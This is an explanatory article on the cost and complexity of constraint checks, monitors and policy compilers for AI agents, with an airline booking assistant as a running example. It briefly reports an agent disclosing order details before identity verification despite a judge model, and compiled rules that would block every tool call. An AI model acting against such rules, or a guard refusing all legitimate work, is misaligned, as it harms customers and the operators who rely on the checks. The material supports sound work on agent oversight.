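# The computational cost of constraint checking and safe-action architectures for AI agents

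## What a constraint check does and how its cost is counted

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as steering a vehicle, moving money, editing files or changing a flight booking. Most agents have to follow constraints, which are rules that permit, forbid or require certain actions or sequences of actions. A constraint check compares what the agent is about to do with a constraint. A safe-action architecture is the software that runs these checks and determines what happens when an action fails one.

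Such software is older than modern AI. Firewalls and operating systems have long monitored programs step by step and stopped them before a forbidden operation. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) defined precisely which rules this method can enforce. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (training by reward) later built comparable checks for machines whose behaviour comes from training. The most recent application is to LLM agents, which are large language models that pursue a task by issuing tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, query a service or change data.

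Constraint checking takes time and computation. Someone has to turn the rules into testable conditions, the agent has to wait while each test runs, and if a test blocks an action, the agent has to find another way to finish the task. This work happens at different times and is measured in different units, so comparing two architectures requires tracking each part separately.

### The agent loop

Agents with a check in place repeat a cycle of four steps:

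1. Observe: the agent receives the current state, *s*, which covers whatever bears on the decision. For a booking assistant that means the customer's records and the conversation so far.
2. Propose: the agent picks an action, *a*. Its policy is the function that leads from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions.
3. Check: the software tests the proposed action against the constraints.
4. Execute: the action takes effect if it passes, and its result becomes part of the next state.

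("Policy" has a second meaning in customer service, where it refers to the company's rulebook. "Written rules" is the safer name for that.)

The check can come before or after the agent chooses an action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by how they alter the agent's choice. In action masking, the software first removes every action it cannot verify, and the agent picks from the rest. In action replacement, the agent chooses freely, and the software tests that one action and substitutes another if it fails. Action projection also works after the choice, but the substitute is the verified action closest to the original. The position of the check affects its cost because masking needs the whole set of verified actions at every step, while replacement needs one test and one fallback action, meaning an action already known to be safe.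 Where computing the whole set takes too long, Krasowski and colleagues regard a prepared fallback as the only feasible option.

An LLM agent can also write out a plan, which the software checks in full before the first tool call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, compares checks made before, during and after a run. Checking the plan can stop harm before anything irreversible happens, but it requires a complete plan. Checking each call at run time suits agents that improvise, though it cannot cover calls the agent has not yet generated. Reviewing the finished run helps with auditing but cannot prevent harm in that run.

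A check after each action falls between the last two. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for agents in regulated businesses, places a check there for effects that nobody can judge in advance. This check cannot undo the action that has just finished, but it can stop the next one. Some rules need a late check. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that verifies an agent's plans and then monitors its calls, uses a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing to it. Testing the write call alone cannot show whether the read will follow, so *Soteria* looks for the read in the plan beforehand and again when the task ends.

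### Hard constraints, soft constraints and the safety function

A hard constraint is a rule the agent must never break, such as "never change a stranger's reservation." A soft constraint allows violations but penalizes them or limits them on average, as in "keep goodwill vouchers under a monthly average."

Besanson argues with a short calculation that a finite penalty, however large, does not turn a soft constraint into a hard one. Suppose a risky action brings a gain *G* with probability 1 − ε and breaks the rule with probability ε, at a penalty *M*, while the safe action brings nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the risk whenever (1 − ε)*G* − ε*M* > 0, or equivalently ε < *G*/(*G* + *M*). With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 10,000, the agent still accepts any risk below about 1%. A larger finite penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. This is why hard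 constraints usually get a separate test that no reward can outweigh.

That test is the safety function, which Krasowski and colleagues write as φ(*s*, *a*). It equals 1 if the software has verified action *a* as safe in state *s*, and 0 otherwise, so an action that scores 0 may still be safe. To compute φ for a physical system, the software typically works out a set that contains every state the action could lead to. It then confirms that all of those states are acceptable, and that from each of them at least one action keeps the system acceptable until the task ends. Without this last condition, a check could approve an action that leads to a state where every available action breaks a rule.

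A check is sound if it never returns 1 for an unsafe action. The software can rarely determine exactly which states an action can reach, so it uses a set that is certain to contain them all but may also include bad states that could never occur. As a result, the check verifies only some of the safe actions and rejects the rest. Missing information can also make a sound check reject a safe action. If a customer proved her identity to a colleague by telephone but the assistant's log doesn't record it, a sound check on the log rejects a change that would have harmed nobody.

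Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, even if the stricter rule forbids every run. A function that always returns 0 is sound but useless. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of guardrails for tool-using agents, therefore pairs soundness with transparency. A check is transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a run that obeys the rules. The hard part of the engineering is building a check that comes close to being both sound and transparent.

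### False positives and false negatives

Two rates measure a check's errors. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. The rates have different denominators, so a low value for one implies nothing about the other. A sound check has a false negative rate of zero, at least relative to the rule as written and the facts the software can see, so all its errors are false positives.

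A judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's action may go ahead, produces both false positives and misses, as does any classifier that blocks actions scoring above a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Besanson recommends accepting more false positives for hard constraints, where a miss is unacceptable by definition, and setting the threshold for soft constraints according to how serious a violation would actually be.

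Published error rates also differ in whether they are measured per run or per action. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a layered guard for LLM agents, reports rates per run. With a learned classifier as its first layer, it blocks 3.6% of harmless runs and misses 3.2% of attacks. With hand-written rules as the first layer instead, it blocks 10.7% and misses 4.7%. A per-action rate looks smaller, but the chance of an error grows with the number of actions in a run. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable actions and its errors are independent, a run of 20 acceptable actions has an 18% chance of at least one false block.

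### A running example: the booking assistant

Airline booking has become a standard test case for rule-following agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has a written set of rules and 13 tools, six of which can change the database. The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, they return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as working out the baggage allowance from the customer's membership tier and cabin class and filling in the number of paid bags.

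One rule requires such an assistant to verify the customer's identity before it changes a reservation. The companion retail domain has a similar rule, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a breach of it. A customer asked to return a camera, and the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first establishing who was asking, even though a judge model was guarding it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of blocked actions in the same two domains, counts a state-changing call before the identity check as a separate type of violation.

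The check can't detect a breach from a single call, because the same change to a reservation is allowed after verification and forbidden before it. It has to track what has happened so far, and two states are enough for this rule. Every conversation starts in the state "unverified". Searches, messages and failed identity checks leave that state unchanged, while a successful identity check changes it to "verified". The "unverified" state has no transition for a call that changes a reservation, so the monitor, the program that follows the agent's calls, blocks it. In "verified", every call is allowed and the state no longer changes.

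Schneider introduced such machines as security automata. In his two-state example, an event removes permission instead of granting it. A program may send messages only until it reads a file. His mechanism terminates a program that breaks the rule. That would serve a customer poorly, so a booking assistant instead receives the reason for the refusal and may try again. It proposes the change, learns that verification is missing, asks for an email address, runs the identity tool and repeats the proposal, which now passes.

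A real version has slightly more to check. The formal rule that Kamath and colleagues write for the retail case requires that the identity check succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the person who passed the check. To enforce the same ownership condition, the automaton must store a customer number next to its state and compare it with the reservation's owner on each change.

This assistant is also a bounded assistant, meaning that it has limited time and computation and may take only certain actions. The airline rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, show how actions can be restricted. The agent may book, modify and cancel flights and handle refunds, but it must get an explicit yes from the customer before any change to the booking database. It transfers the customer to a human only when a request falls outside its powers. It may make only one tool call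 at a time, so the checks cannot overlap and the customer waits for each of them.

### The units of cost

Offline cost is the computation done before the agent acts, and online cost is the computation spent on checks while it acts. Offline work can be reused across many runs. In *VIGIL* (2026), a system that compiles the instructions for coding agents into logical rules, guarding one run takes 4.38 s on average. A single language-model call that compiles the rules accounts for 92.5% of this time, and the online check takes 0.27 s. An operator who stores the compiled rules needs to make that call only once. Offline cost also includes human work. He et al. spent a few hours on each domain turning written rules into formulas, and the airline domain needed 24 of them.

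Online cost usually appears first as latency, the time the agent waits. The mean is used to estimate the total wait over a long run, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 of 100 checks finish, describes the slow cases. For simple code the two are close. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a filter that redacts sensitive text takes 237 microseconds on average and 327 at the 95th percentile. Steps that involve a language model vary much more. With one small model, the planning step in Soteria has a median of 0.53 s and a 99th percentile of 7.95 s. Because a run contains many checks, it can easily include a slow one. Across 20 independent checks, the chance that at least one exceeds the 95th percentile is 64%.

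Much of the difference in time between model-based checks comes from the number of tokens they use. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *Safety Sentry* (2026) reports timings for two guards on the same agent, which takes 3.75 s per step without a guard. One guard writes a reasoned verdict averaging 78 tokens and adds 1.57 s. The other answers in three tokens and adds 0.15 s, but it gives no reasons, so a human reviewer has to work out why it objected.

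Sah and colleagues count model calls separately from tool calls and turns (full exchanges between the agent and its environment). A refused action triggers more model calls without adding a turn or an executed tool call, so counting only turns would miss most of the computation.

Arithmetic operations and memory describe the load on the hardware. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion operations to read 1,000 tokens. It also needs about 16 gigabytes of memory to hold its parameters at two bytes each. The two-state automaton needs a few comparisons and one stored bit per conversation.

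### Adding up the time

For a single run the online cost in time is roughly

added time = *n* · t_check + *b* · t_recover

where *n* is the number of checked actions, t_check the mean time per check, *b* the number of blocks, and t_recover the mean time from a refusal to a proposal that passes.

Suppose the booking assistant makes 20 checked calls and the monitor blocks two of them. Assume each recovery takes 15 s, which is four agent steps at the 3.75 s per step measured in Safety Sentry, excluding the customer's typing. Agent-Sentry gives two realistic times for the check itself: its judge model takes 1.2 s per call on average, and its deterministic layers take at most a few milliseconds per action.

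| Type of check | Time per check | 20 checks | 2 recoveries | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 1.2 s | 24 s | 30 s | 54 s |
| Deterministic rule | 3 ms | 0.06 s | 30 s | about 30 s |

Twenty steps of 3.75 s take 75 s without a guard. The judge makes the run 72% longer and the rule makes it 40% longer, so the rule adds more than half as much time as the judge even though its check is 400 times as fast. With one block in every ten actions and 15 s per recovery, checking takes more time than recovery only when each check takes more than 1.5 s.

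Besanson's design rule is that a check should take no longer than a tool call and always less time than a model call. This is sound advice for the first term of the formula, the time spent on checks, but it doesn't address the second, the time spent on recoveries. The second term rises with the false positive rate, so a slower check that makes fewer mistakes can take less time overall. If all 20 proposals are acceptable and the check wrongly blocks 5% of them, the expected loss is one recovery, or 15 s, which is as long as 20 checks of 0.75 s each.

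The formula assumes that every recovery succeeds, but in practice many fail. It also ignores the time that a block can save. In Soteria, the median step took about 1 s with the monitor on and 2.5 s with it off, because early refusals kept the agent out of mistaken sequences that took a long time to repair. *b* is also hard to know in advance. Ray proves that once a block changes what the agent proposes next, records of an unguarded agent may not be enough to predict how the guarded one will perform. Replaying old logs through a new check gives a fair estimate of t_check, but measuring the number of blocks and the time lost to them requires running the agent with the check in place.

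## How checking cost grows with rules, plans and agents

The two-state automaton for the booking assistant needs only a few comparisons per tool call, however long the conversation lasts. The computation needed grows much faster when the operator adds rules, wants guarantees about whole plans, or runs several agents at once. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory a computer needs grows with the size of the input, which here might be a plan, a rulebook or a description of the agents.

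### Complexity classes

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm always solves it within about n^c steps, where n is the size of the input and c is a fixed number. Such problems belong to the class P, and computer scientists usually call them tractable. Reading through a plan of n actions takes about n steps, and comparing every action with every other takes about n^2. Trying every subset of the actions takes 2^n steps, which is not polynomial. At a billion subsets per second, trying every subset takes about a second for 30 actions, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60.

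The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can verify in polynomial time. One example is whether a trip through 40 cities is possible for under $5,000. A proposed itinerary is easy to check, though finding one may take a long search. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such evidence. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The time may still be exponential, since the computer can reuse memory. 2EXPTIME allows running times such as 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that gives the right answer for every input, no matter how long it runs. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

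These labels describe the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023), a survey of complexity results that bear on moral decisions, gives several reasons to interpret them cautiously. An exponential algorithm is practical if the inputs stay small, and a polynomial one that takes n^100 steps is useless. In many NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as anything in NP), only one part of the input causes the exponential growth, so the other parts can grow without making the running time grow exponentially. If P and NP differ, as Stenseke assumes, an NP-completeness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that is exact on every input, but it does not predict how long checking one airline's rulebook will take. Even an undecidable problem can have many cases that are easy to settle.

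### Following one rule, and following twenty

A monitor stores a rule's automaton as a table. When the agent makes a call, the monitor uses the current state and the type of call to look up the next state. This lookup takes the same time no matter how many calls the agent has already made. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compiles rules from a small language into such tables. The checker compiled five rules in 0.065 ms and evaluated 1,000 events in 4.0 ms, or 4 microseconds per event.

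The size of the table depends on the form of the rule. "Never do a" needs two states, "b must follow a" needs three, and "b must follow a within k steps" needs k + 2 because the automaton has to count the steps. A longer deadline therefore uses more memory but doesn't slow down each lookup.

Only the lookup takes constant time. The software must first determine what kind of event has occurred. Recognising a tool call by its name is trivial, but deciding whether a customer's message amounts to an explicit yes may require a language model, which then accounts for nearly all of the computation.

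Suppose the booking assistant has 20 rules, each with its own two-state automaton. A monitor that follows them separately does 20 lookups per tool call and stores 20 bits per conversation. With 13 tools, the tables have 20 × 2 × 13 = 520 entries. An engineer could merge the rules into a single automaton, known as the product, whose states are combinations of the rules' states. The product needs only one lookup per call, but saving 19 lookups doesn't justify the memory it can require. It can have 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, so at four bytes per entry its table could fill about 55 megabytes, and ten more rules could bring it to about 56 gigabytes.

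The million states are an upper limit. If all 20 rules wait for the same identity check, the 20 automata switch together and the product has only two reachable states. Rules with unrelated triggers come closer to the limit.

Separate monitors are enough to detect a breach, because a run breaks the rulebook exactly when it breaks at least one rule. The operator needs the product of the monitors to find out what the agent can still do. Suppose one rule requires a cancellation within three steps of the customer's confirmation, and another forbids cancellations until a supervisor approves. If the customer confirms and the supervisor is away for the next three steps, the agent can obey either rule but not both. Separate monitors report nothing until the deadline passes or the agent tries to cancel. Predicting the conflict requires a search over combined states, and shields have to do this search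 for every situation before the agent starts.

### Checking every path before the run

A monitor checks only the run that happens. To find out before deployment whether any run could break a rule, software has to examine every possible run. *Agentproof* does this for agents whose developers have defined the work as a graph, with nodes for model calls, tool calls and human approvals, and edges for the permitted transitions. It pairs each node with each state of a rule's automaton and searches outward from the starting pair. If the search reaches a pair that violates the rule, the path to it is an example of the violation. With |V| nodes and |Q| automaton states there are at most |V|·|Q| pairs, so a 12-node graph and a two-state rule give at most 24.

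When twenty such rules must all hold, software that checks them one at a time examines at most 480 pairs. Merging the rules first would raise that limit to about 12.6 million. Rules joined by "or" need the merged automaton. For example, if the agent must either write a log entry or notify an auditor, one path may skip the log and another may skip the auditor, while no path skips both. Two separate searches would each report a fault even though every path satisfies the combined rule.

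Xavier and colleagues tested the method on 18 workflows they had written themselves and compared it with ten random runs of each. The graph search found every breach of the main rule types that the random runs had exposed. It also found a drafted email that went out without human review, on a path that none of the random runs had taken. The researchers had planted typical faults in the workflows, so the results show that the tool can find such faults, but not how common they are. The search also treats every branch as possible, including those the program's logic would never take, and the study did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

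Rapid growth in checking time can matter little at ordinary workflow sizes. In the same study, simple structural checks, such as a search for dead ends, took 4 ms on a graph of 1,000 nodes and 105 ms on one of 5,000. Five times as many nodes took 26 times as long because parts of the code scanned the edges inefficiently. The study's workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes, so their users would never notice the slowdown.

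This approach helps less when an agent chooses freely among its tools. The agent's graph is then essentially one model node with edges to and from every tool, so the agent can always skip the identity check and reach the tool that changes a reservation. The search correctly finds that a breach is possible, but the operator still needs a monitor to prevent it.

*Agentproof* keeps |Q| small by restricting its rule language. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is more general because its rules can nest words such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to any depth. To check whether every run of a model M satisfies a formula φ, the standard method builds an automaton for the runs that break φ, then searches the product of that automaton and M. Each automaton state records which parts of the formula still have to come true, so a formula with |φ| parts can produce up to about 2^|φ| states. The total time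 is therefore |M|·2^O(|φ|), where O(|φ|) means "at most a constant times |φ|". Lichtenstein and Pnueli published this bound in 1985.

Checking time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and it can double with each part added to a rule. A rule with ten parts therefore multiplies the search by roughly a thousand at worst. Most rules are short, so the size of the model is usually the greater obstacle.

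### Several agents at once

With several agents, the model has to cover every combination of their states. Ten agents with ten states each have 10 billion combined states, although listing each agent's states separately gives only 100.

The difference matters for branching-time logic, which can describe what remains possible at each point in a run. An airline might require that from every state the agents can reach, some sequence of steps still leads to a human operator. In CTL, the standard branching-time logic, checking a formula φ takes time proportional to |M|·|φ| if an engineer has already written out the whole model M. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper proved in 2000 that if the input is the list of agents instead, the problem is PSPACE-complete in their total size. Each combined state is just ten numbers, so it takes little memory, but in the worst case the algorithm has to visit exponentially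 many states.

A runtime monitor avoids this growth because the agents are in only one combined state at a time. It does the same lookups per event as before, provided it receives all the agents' events in the right order.

Harder questions concern what an agent can guarantee regardless of how the others act. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic for such questions and showed in a 2002 paper that the time needed to answer them ranges from polynomial to unbounded. Checking a simple goal, such as keeping the system out of unsafe states, takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. But the model has to list every combination of simultaneous moves in each state, and five agents with 13 tools each have 371,293 such combinations.

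If the goal can be any LTL formula, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. The formula's automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. A strategy also has to respond to events without guessing what comes next, and an automaton that works this way can be exponentially larger again. If the agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, the problem becomes undecidable. Limiting their memory makes it decidable again. For example, agents without memory have a finite number of strategies, so a computer can in principle try them all.

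Stenseke reports a similar pattern for planning under uncertainty. Planning is PSPACE-complete for a single agent with a partial view and a limited number of steps. It is harder still for cooperating agents that each have different information, and without the step limit it is undecidable even for the single agent. Modelling what agents believe about each other adds more computation. An agent that considers four models of the others at each of four levels ("she thinks that I think...") has to solve about 4^4 = 256 planning problems. Stopping after two levels reduces this to 16. This may sacrifice little performance, since Stenseke cites experiments in which artificial agents gained no notable advantage from more than two levels.

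### Rules about acts and rules about consequences

Researchers have also analysed the cost of checking an agent's plans against moral principles such as "do no harm". *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) starts from a planning model in which actions change facts about the world. The modeller gives each action and each fact a number, negative for bad and positive for good. The software then decides whether a given plan is permissible under a given principle. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes this approach as a reduction of moral permissibility to model checking, in which each principle is written as a formula and the plan is checked against it.

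| Principle | What the check has to establish | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in the plan is bad in itself | Linear in the length of the plan |
| Do no harm | Any harm at the end would remain whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm at the end serves as a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | No bad act, no bad aim, some good aim, no harm as a means, and more good than bad overall | co-NP-complete |
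| Utilitarianism | No reachable state has a higher total value | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have avoided any harm that remains | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm check takes a lot of computation because a harm can have more than one sufficient cause. If the booking assistant cancels a customer's seat and also lets the payment deadline pass, leaving out either step alone would not save the seat. The check therefore has to consider leaving out both, and in general every subset of the plan's actions. A computer can work through the 1,048,576 subsets of a 20-action plan, but this method is not feasible for a plan of 60. To prove that no shortcut works in general, Lindner and colleagues encode a logical formula in a plan. Each optional action sets one variable to true, and the agent can avoid the harm only if some choice of actions satisfies the formula.

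Checking a plan against utilitarianism takes more computation because it requires establishing that nothing the agent could have done would have led to a better state, which is as hard as planning itself. Asimov's first law, under which a robot must not cause harm or allow it through inaction, is just as hard to check, even though it has the form of a strict rule. The computation required therefore depends mainly on how many alternatives have to be considered, so a duty to prevent harm is harder to check than a ban on certain acts, which requires examining only the acts in the plan.

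Such a duty can also be impossible to fulfil. In the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people only by diverting a runaway trolley towards one other person, so neither acting nor standing by satisfies the Asimovian principle. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a moral problem is a conflict, meaning that no plan meets all of its requirements.

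An earlier paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005), ranked the theories differently, with hedonism the least complex and consequentialism and deontology in equivalent classes. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's 2020 journal article, as Stenseke reports it, again found deontology linear and utilitarianism PSPACE-complete. The disagreement probably comes from the definitions. In Lindner and colleagues' model, someone has already labelled every action as good or bad, and the check only reads the labels. A method that has to work out the labels needs extra computation to do so.

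Stenseke points out that a machine can follow stored rules of the form "in situation X, do Y" in constant time, but only if it recognises X correctly and Y is right in every instance of X. A rule can also take little computation but require knowledge that is very hard to get, as one version of the Golden Rule shows. An agent that tests two actions against five preferences of each of 8 billion people needs 80 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do within minutes, but the agent would also need to know the preferences of everyone on Earth.

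### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke concludes from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The argument depends on a strict definition of "perfect", under which a machine must find the exact answer that a moral theory prescribes, for any problem of the relevant kind, in polynomial time. Stenseke also assumes that real problems are at least as hard as formal ones, because real situations contain at least as much information.

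The demand for exactness is hardest to meet for theories that prescribe the best outcome. Even with perfect foresight, an agent with n possible actions has about 2^n combinations to compare, and more if order matters. Four actions already give 64 ordered plans. Stenseke considers the reply that morality requires only permissible actions, but rejects it because someone would have to justify where the threshold lies. That is a fair moral objection, but a threshold also changes the computational problem. Deontological permissibility can be tested exactly in linear time. Double effect requires, among other conditions, that a plan's final state have a positive total value, which can be tested by simulating the plan once. Requiring more good than bad, instead of the best reachable state, reduces this part of the check from PSPACE-complete to polynomial time.

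The assumption about real situations is weaker. A class of problems can be hard because of a few contrived cases, and extra detail may rule those cases out. For example, no airline would produce the plan that encodes a logical formula. But nobody has shown that the problems real agents face avoid the hard cases. Stenseke points out that the simplifications that make a calculation feasible may also misrepresent the world.

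Planning under uncertainty is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. Agents that handle bookings or edit files, however, work on tasks that end, and Dantas and colleagues define an LLM agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions.

The results support only the narrower claim that no machine can compute the exact optimum for every problem of these kinds in a reasonable time. If human reasoning is a form of computation, people can't either. Stenseke proposes that moral theories should demand only what their followers can compute, and by that standard the results count against the theories as much as against the machines.

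Approximation can sometimes reduce the computation needed. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and their probabilities, are a common tool for predicting consequences. Exact calculation with them is NP-hard, and so is approximation in general. But if no conditional probability in the network is close to zero, an algorithm can approximate the answer in polynomial time. This condition is a problem for safety work, where the main concern is often rare disasters.

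An approximate check is acceptable for hard constraints if it never accepts a plan that violates them. Lindner and colleagues' definitions allow a simple check of this kind, because the do-no-harm principles and Asimov's law restrict only plans whose final state contains a harmful fact. Software can simulate a plan once and accept it if the final state contains no such fact. Every plan accepted this way satisfies these principles, and only the remaining plans need the computationally demanding search. An operator who cannot run that search can reject all the remaining plans, but this blocks some plans whose harm was unavoidable.

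Restricting the rule language also makes checking easier. Formal logics of obligation and permission are often intractable, and one in Stenseke's survey is undecidable. Another in the survey is tractable because it applies obligations and permissions only to simple statements and their negations. *Agentproof* similarly limits rules to seven forms. All 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote fit these forms, but they chose the policies partly to exercise each form, so this is weak evidence about what operators need.

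A restricted language can also change what a rule means. One of the 15 policies requires an approval after each deployment of new software. An agent breaks this kind of rule, as the language defines it, only if it deploys again before the approval arrives, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves is not a violation. An operator who wants approval before deployment has to write a different rule.

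## Turning written rules into conditions a machine can check

Automata, workflow graphs and temporal formulas all require precise rules. An airline's rulebook, written in ordinary prose, may require the customer's agreement before a change without defining agreement, and it rarely lists which tool calls count as changes. An engineer or a language model has to settle these points before any check can run. Most of this work is done offline, but a mistake carries over into every later check.

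### Five steps from a rule to an action

Wray, Jones and Laird (2023), in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, divide the work into five steps:

1. Internalisation: the agent maps the written rule onto concepts it can represent. "Do not follow too closely" needs a definition of "too closely".
2. Context mapping: it works out which rules are relevant now. A ban on passing on the right makes sense only in countries that drive on the right, but the rule itself rarely includes that condition.
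3. Grounding: it ties the rule's terms to particular objects, such as the car directly ahead.
4. Selection: it chooses an action in the light of both its goals and the grounded rules.
5. Conflict mitigation: if the rules point to incompatible actions, it ranks them, sets some aside or looks for a new option.

A Sudoku solver can skip most of the work of turning written rules into checkable conditions. The whole grid is visible, "row" and "cell" each have one meaning, and the same rules apply throughout. The puzzle is also designed so that its rules never conflict, and applying a rule can only remove candidate moves.

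The way a written rule is turned into a condition can alone change the result of a check. For example, the airline rules in τ²-Bench don't make clear whether one explicit yes from the customer covers several changes that the agent announced together. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a study of a compiler for written policies, scored the same recorded conversations under both readings. It found that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's state-changing calls broke a rule if each change needed a separate yes, compared with 36.8% if one yes covered the whole batch.

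Grounding a rule may require the agent to measure something. American learner drivers learn to stay three seconds behind the car ahead on a dry road. The gap in seconds is the distance to that car divided by the driver's own speed, so at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) the driver must stay 75 metres back. The speedometer shows the speed, but many cars have no gauge for the gap, so the driver has to look ahead and estimate it. Complying with a rule can therefore add candidate actions as well as rule them out. Wray and colleagues note that a following-distance indicator makes the extra measurement unnecessary, so the work a rule creates depends partly on what the agent can observe.

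Some rules add steps to the task. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), which describes control software for in-car assistants, uses the rule that switching on the air conditioning must also close any window more than 20% open. The compiled rule contains a tool that reads the window positions, a threshold, and a template for the call that closes a window. When the driver asks for air conditioning, the software reads the positions and adds a closing call for each window above the threshold. If the compiler cannot validate the arguments of such a call, it drops the call. This prevents invalid calls, but the rule becomes advisory and is no longer enforced.

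Conflicts can force an agent to break a rule knowingly. If another car cuts in during heavy traffic, the driver immediately breaks the three-second rule. Wray and colleagues suggest that holding speed and slowly rebuilding the gap is probably better than braking sharply. A rule like this can't serve as a hard constraint, because other drivers can cause the agent to break it no matter what the agent does.

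### Valid syntax and correct meaning

Language models now do much of the translation from prose into formal languages. Software can immediately check whether the output has valid syntax, but it is much harder to establish that the output has the right meaning.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models write valid and correct problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input language for planning software. Each model received a task description and a file defining the possible actions, and had to write the starting state and the goal. An algorithm then tested whether the result was equivalent to a reference version. Of GPT-4o's outputs, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The highest share of correct outputs, 34.2%, came from a version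 of Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained on the task. Many of the errors occurred because the models declared object types, as many published examples do, even though the supplied file had none.

Newer models do far better than the 24.8% to 34.2% that Dantas and colleagues cite as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. That range comes from models dating from 2024. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran samples of 60 Planetarium problems through a pipeline that returns errors to the model for up to two repairs. GPT-5.5 reached 93% without an example in the prompt and 98% with one, while Opus 4.7 reached 100% in both cases. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, reached only 27% and 42%. Each problem took about 17 s with GPT-5.5 and 50 to 81 s with Opus 4.7.

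The same gap appears in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that adds numbers and durations. The pipeline accepted 93% to 100% of the two stronger models' outputs, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. Because a different but equally valid encoding counts as a mismatch, the true error rate is unknown. The pipeline itself used a judge model to check meaning, but that model's reliability is doubtful. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs from the GPT-4.1-mini runs by hand, the judge's verdicts matched theirs on only 13.

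Planning problems are also easier to translate than a rulebook, because the benchmark descriptions already resemble the formal output. Evidence on rules is more mixed. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with software that enforces valid syntax and supplies relevant examples. With one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of syntactically valid temporal-logic formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% of the formulas were correct. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested modern models on engineering requirements. The models often succeeded on rules with a clear trigger and response, but did much worse on rules involving permissions, exclusions or differences between roles, even short ones. Access rules are largely of this harder type, such as "Only the account holder may cancel."

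A translator that gets most rules right can still produce a rulebook with errors. Suppose it translates each of Soteria's 24 airline formulas correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all 24 right only 29% of the time.

### What policy compilers check

A policy compiler turns a written rulebook into rules that a program can evaluate, and most recent ones add further checks around the language model. Yu and colleagues' compiler splits the document into clauses and has a model match each clause with a condition and the tools it should guard. The model must choose from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", that an engineer has already written tests for. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules that win a majority vote.

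Before the vote, ordinary code looks for rules that cannot work. The retail rulebook tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could ever have got past it. For each condition π, the compiler stores Enable(π), the set of tools that can make it true. If T is the set of tools that the rule guards, the repair is

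T ← T \ Enable(π)

which removes those tools from the guarded set. Similar comparisons find rules that test an argument the tool doesn't have, and rules that require confirmation for a mere lookup. Such defects affected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop. When Yu and colleagues switched all the checks off in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A stronger model did not remove the problem. One of its rules guarded all 14 airline tools with a condition that no tool could ever make true, and would have refused every call.

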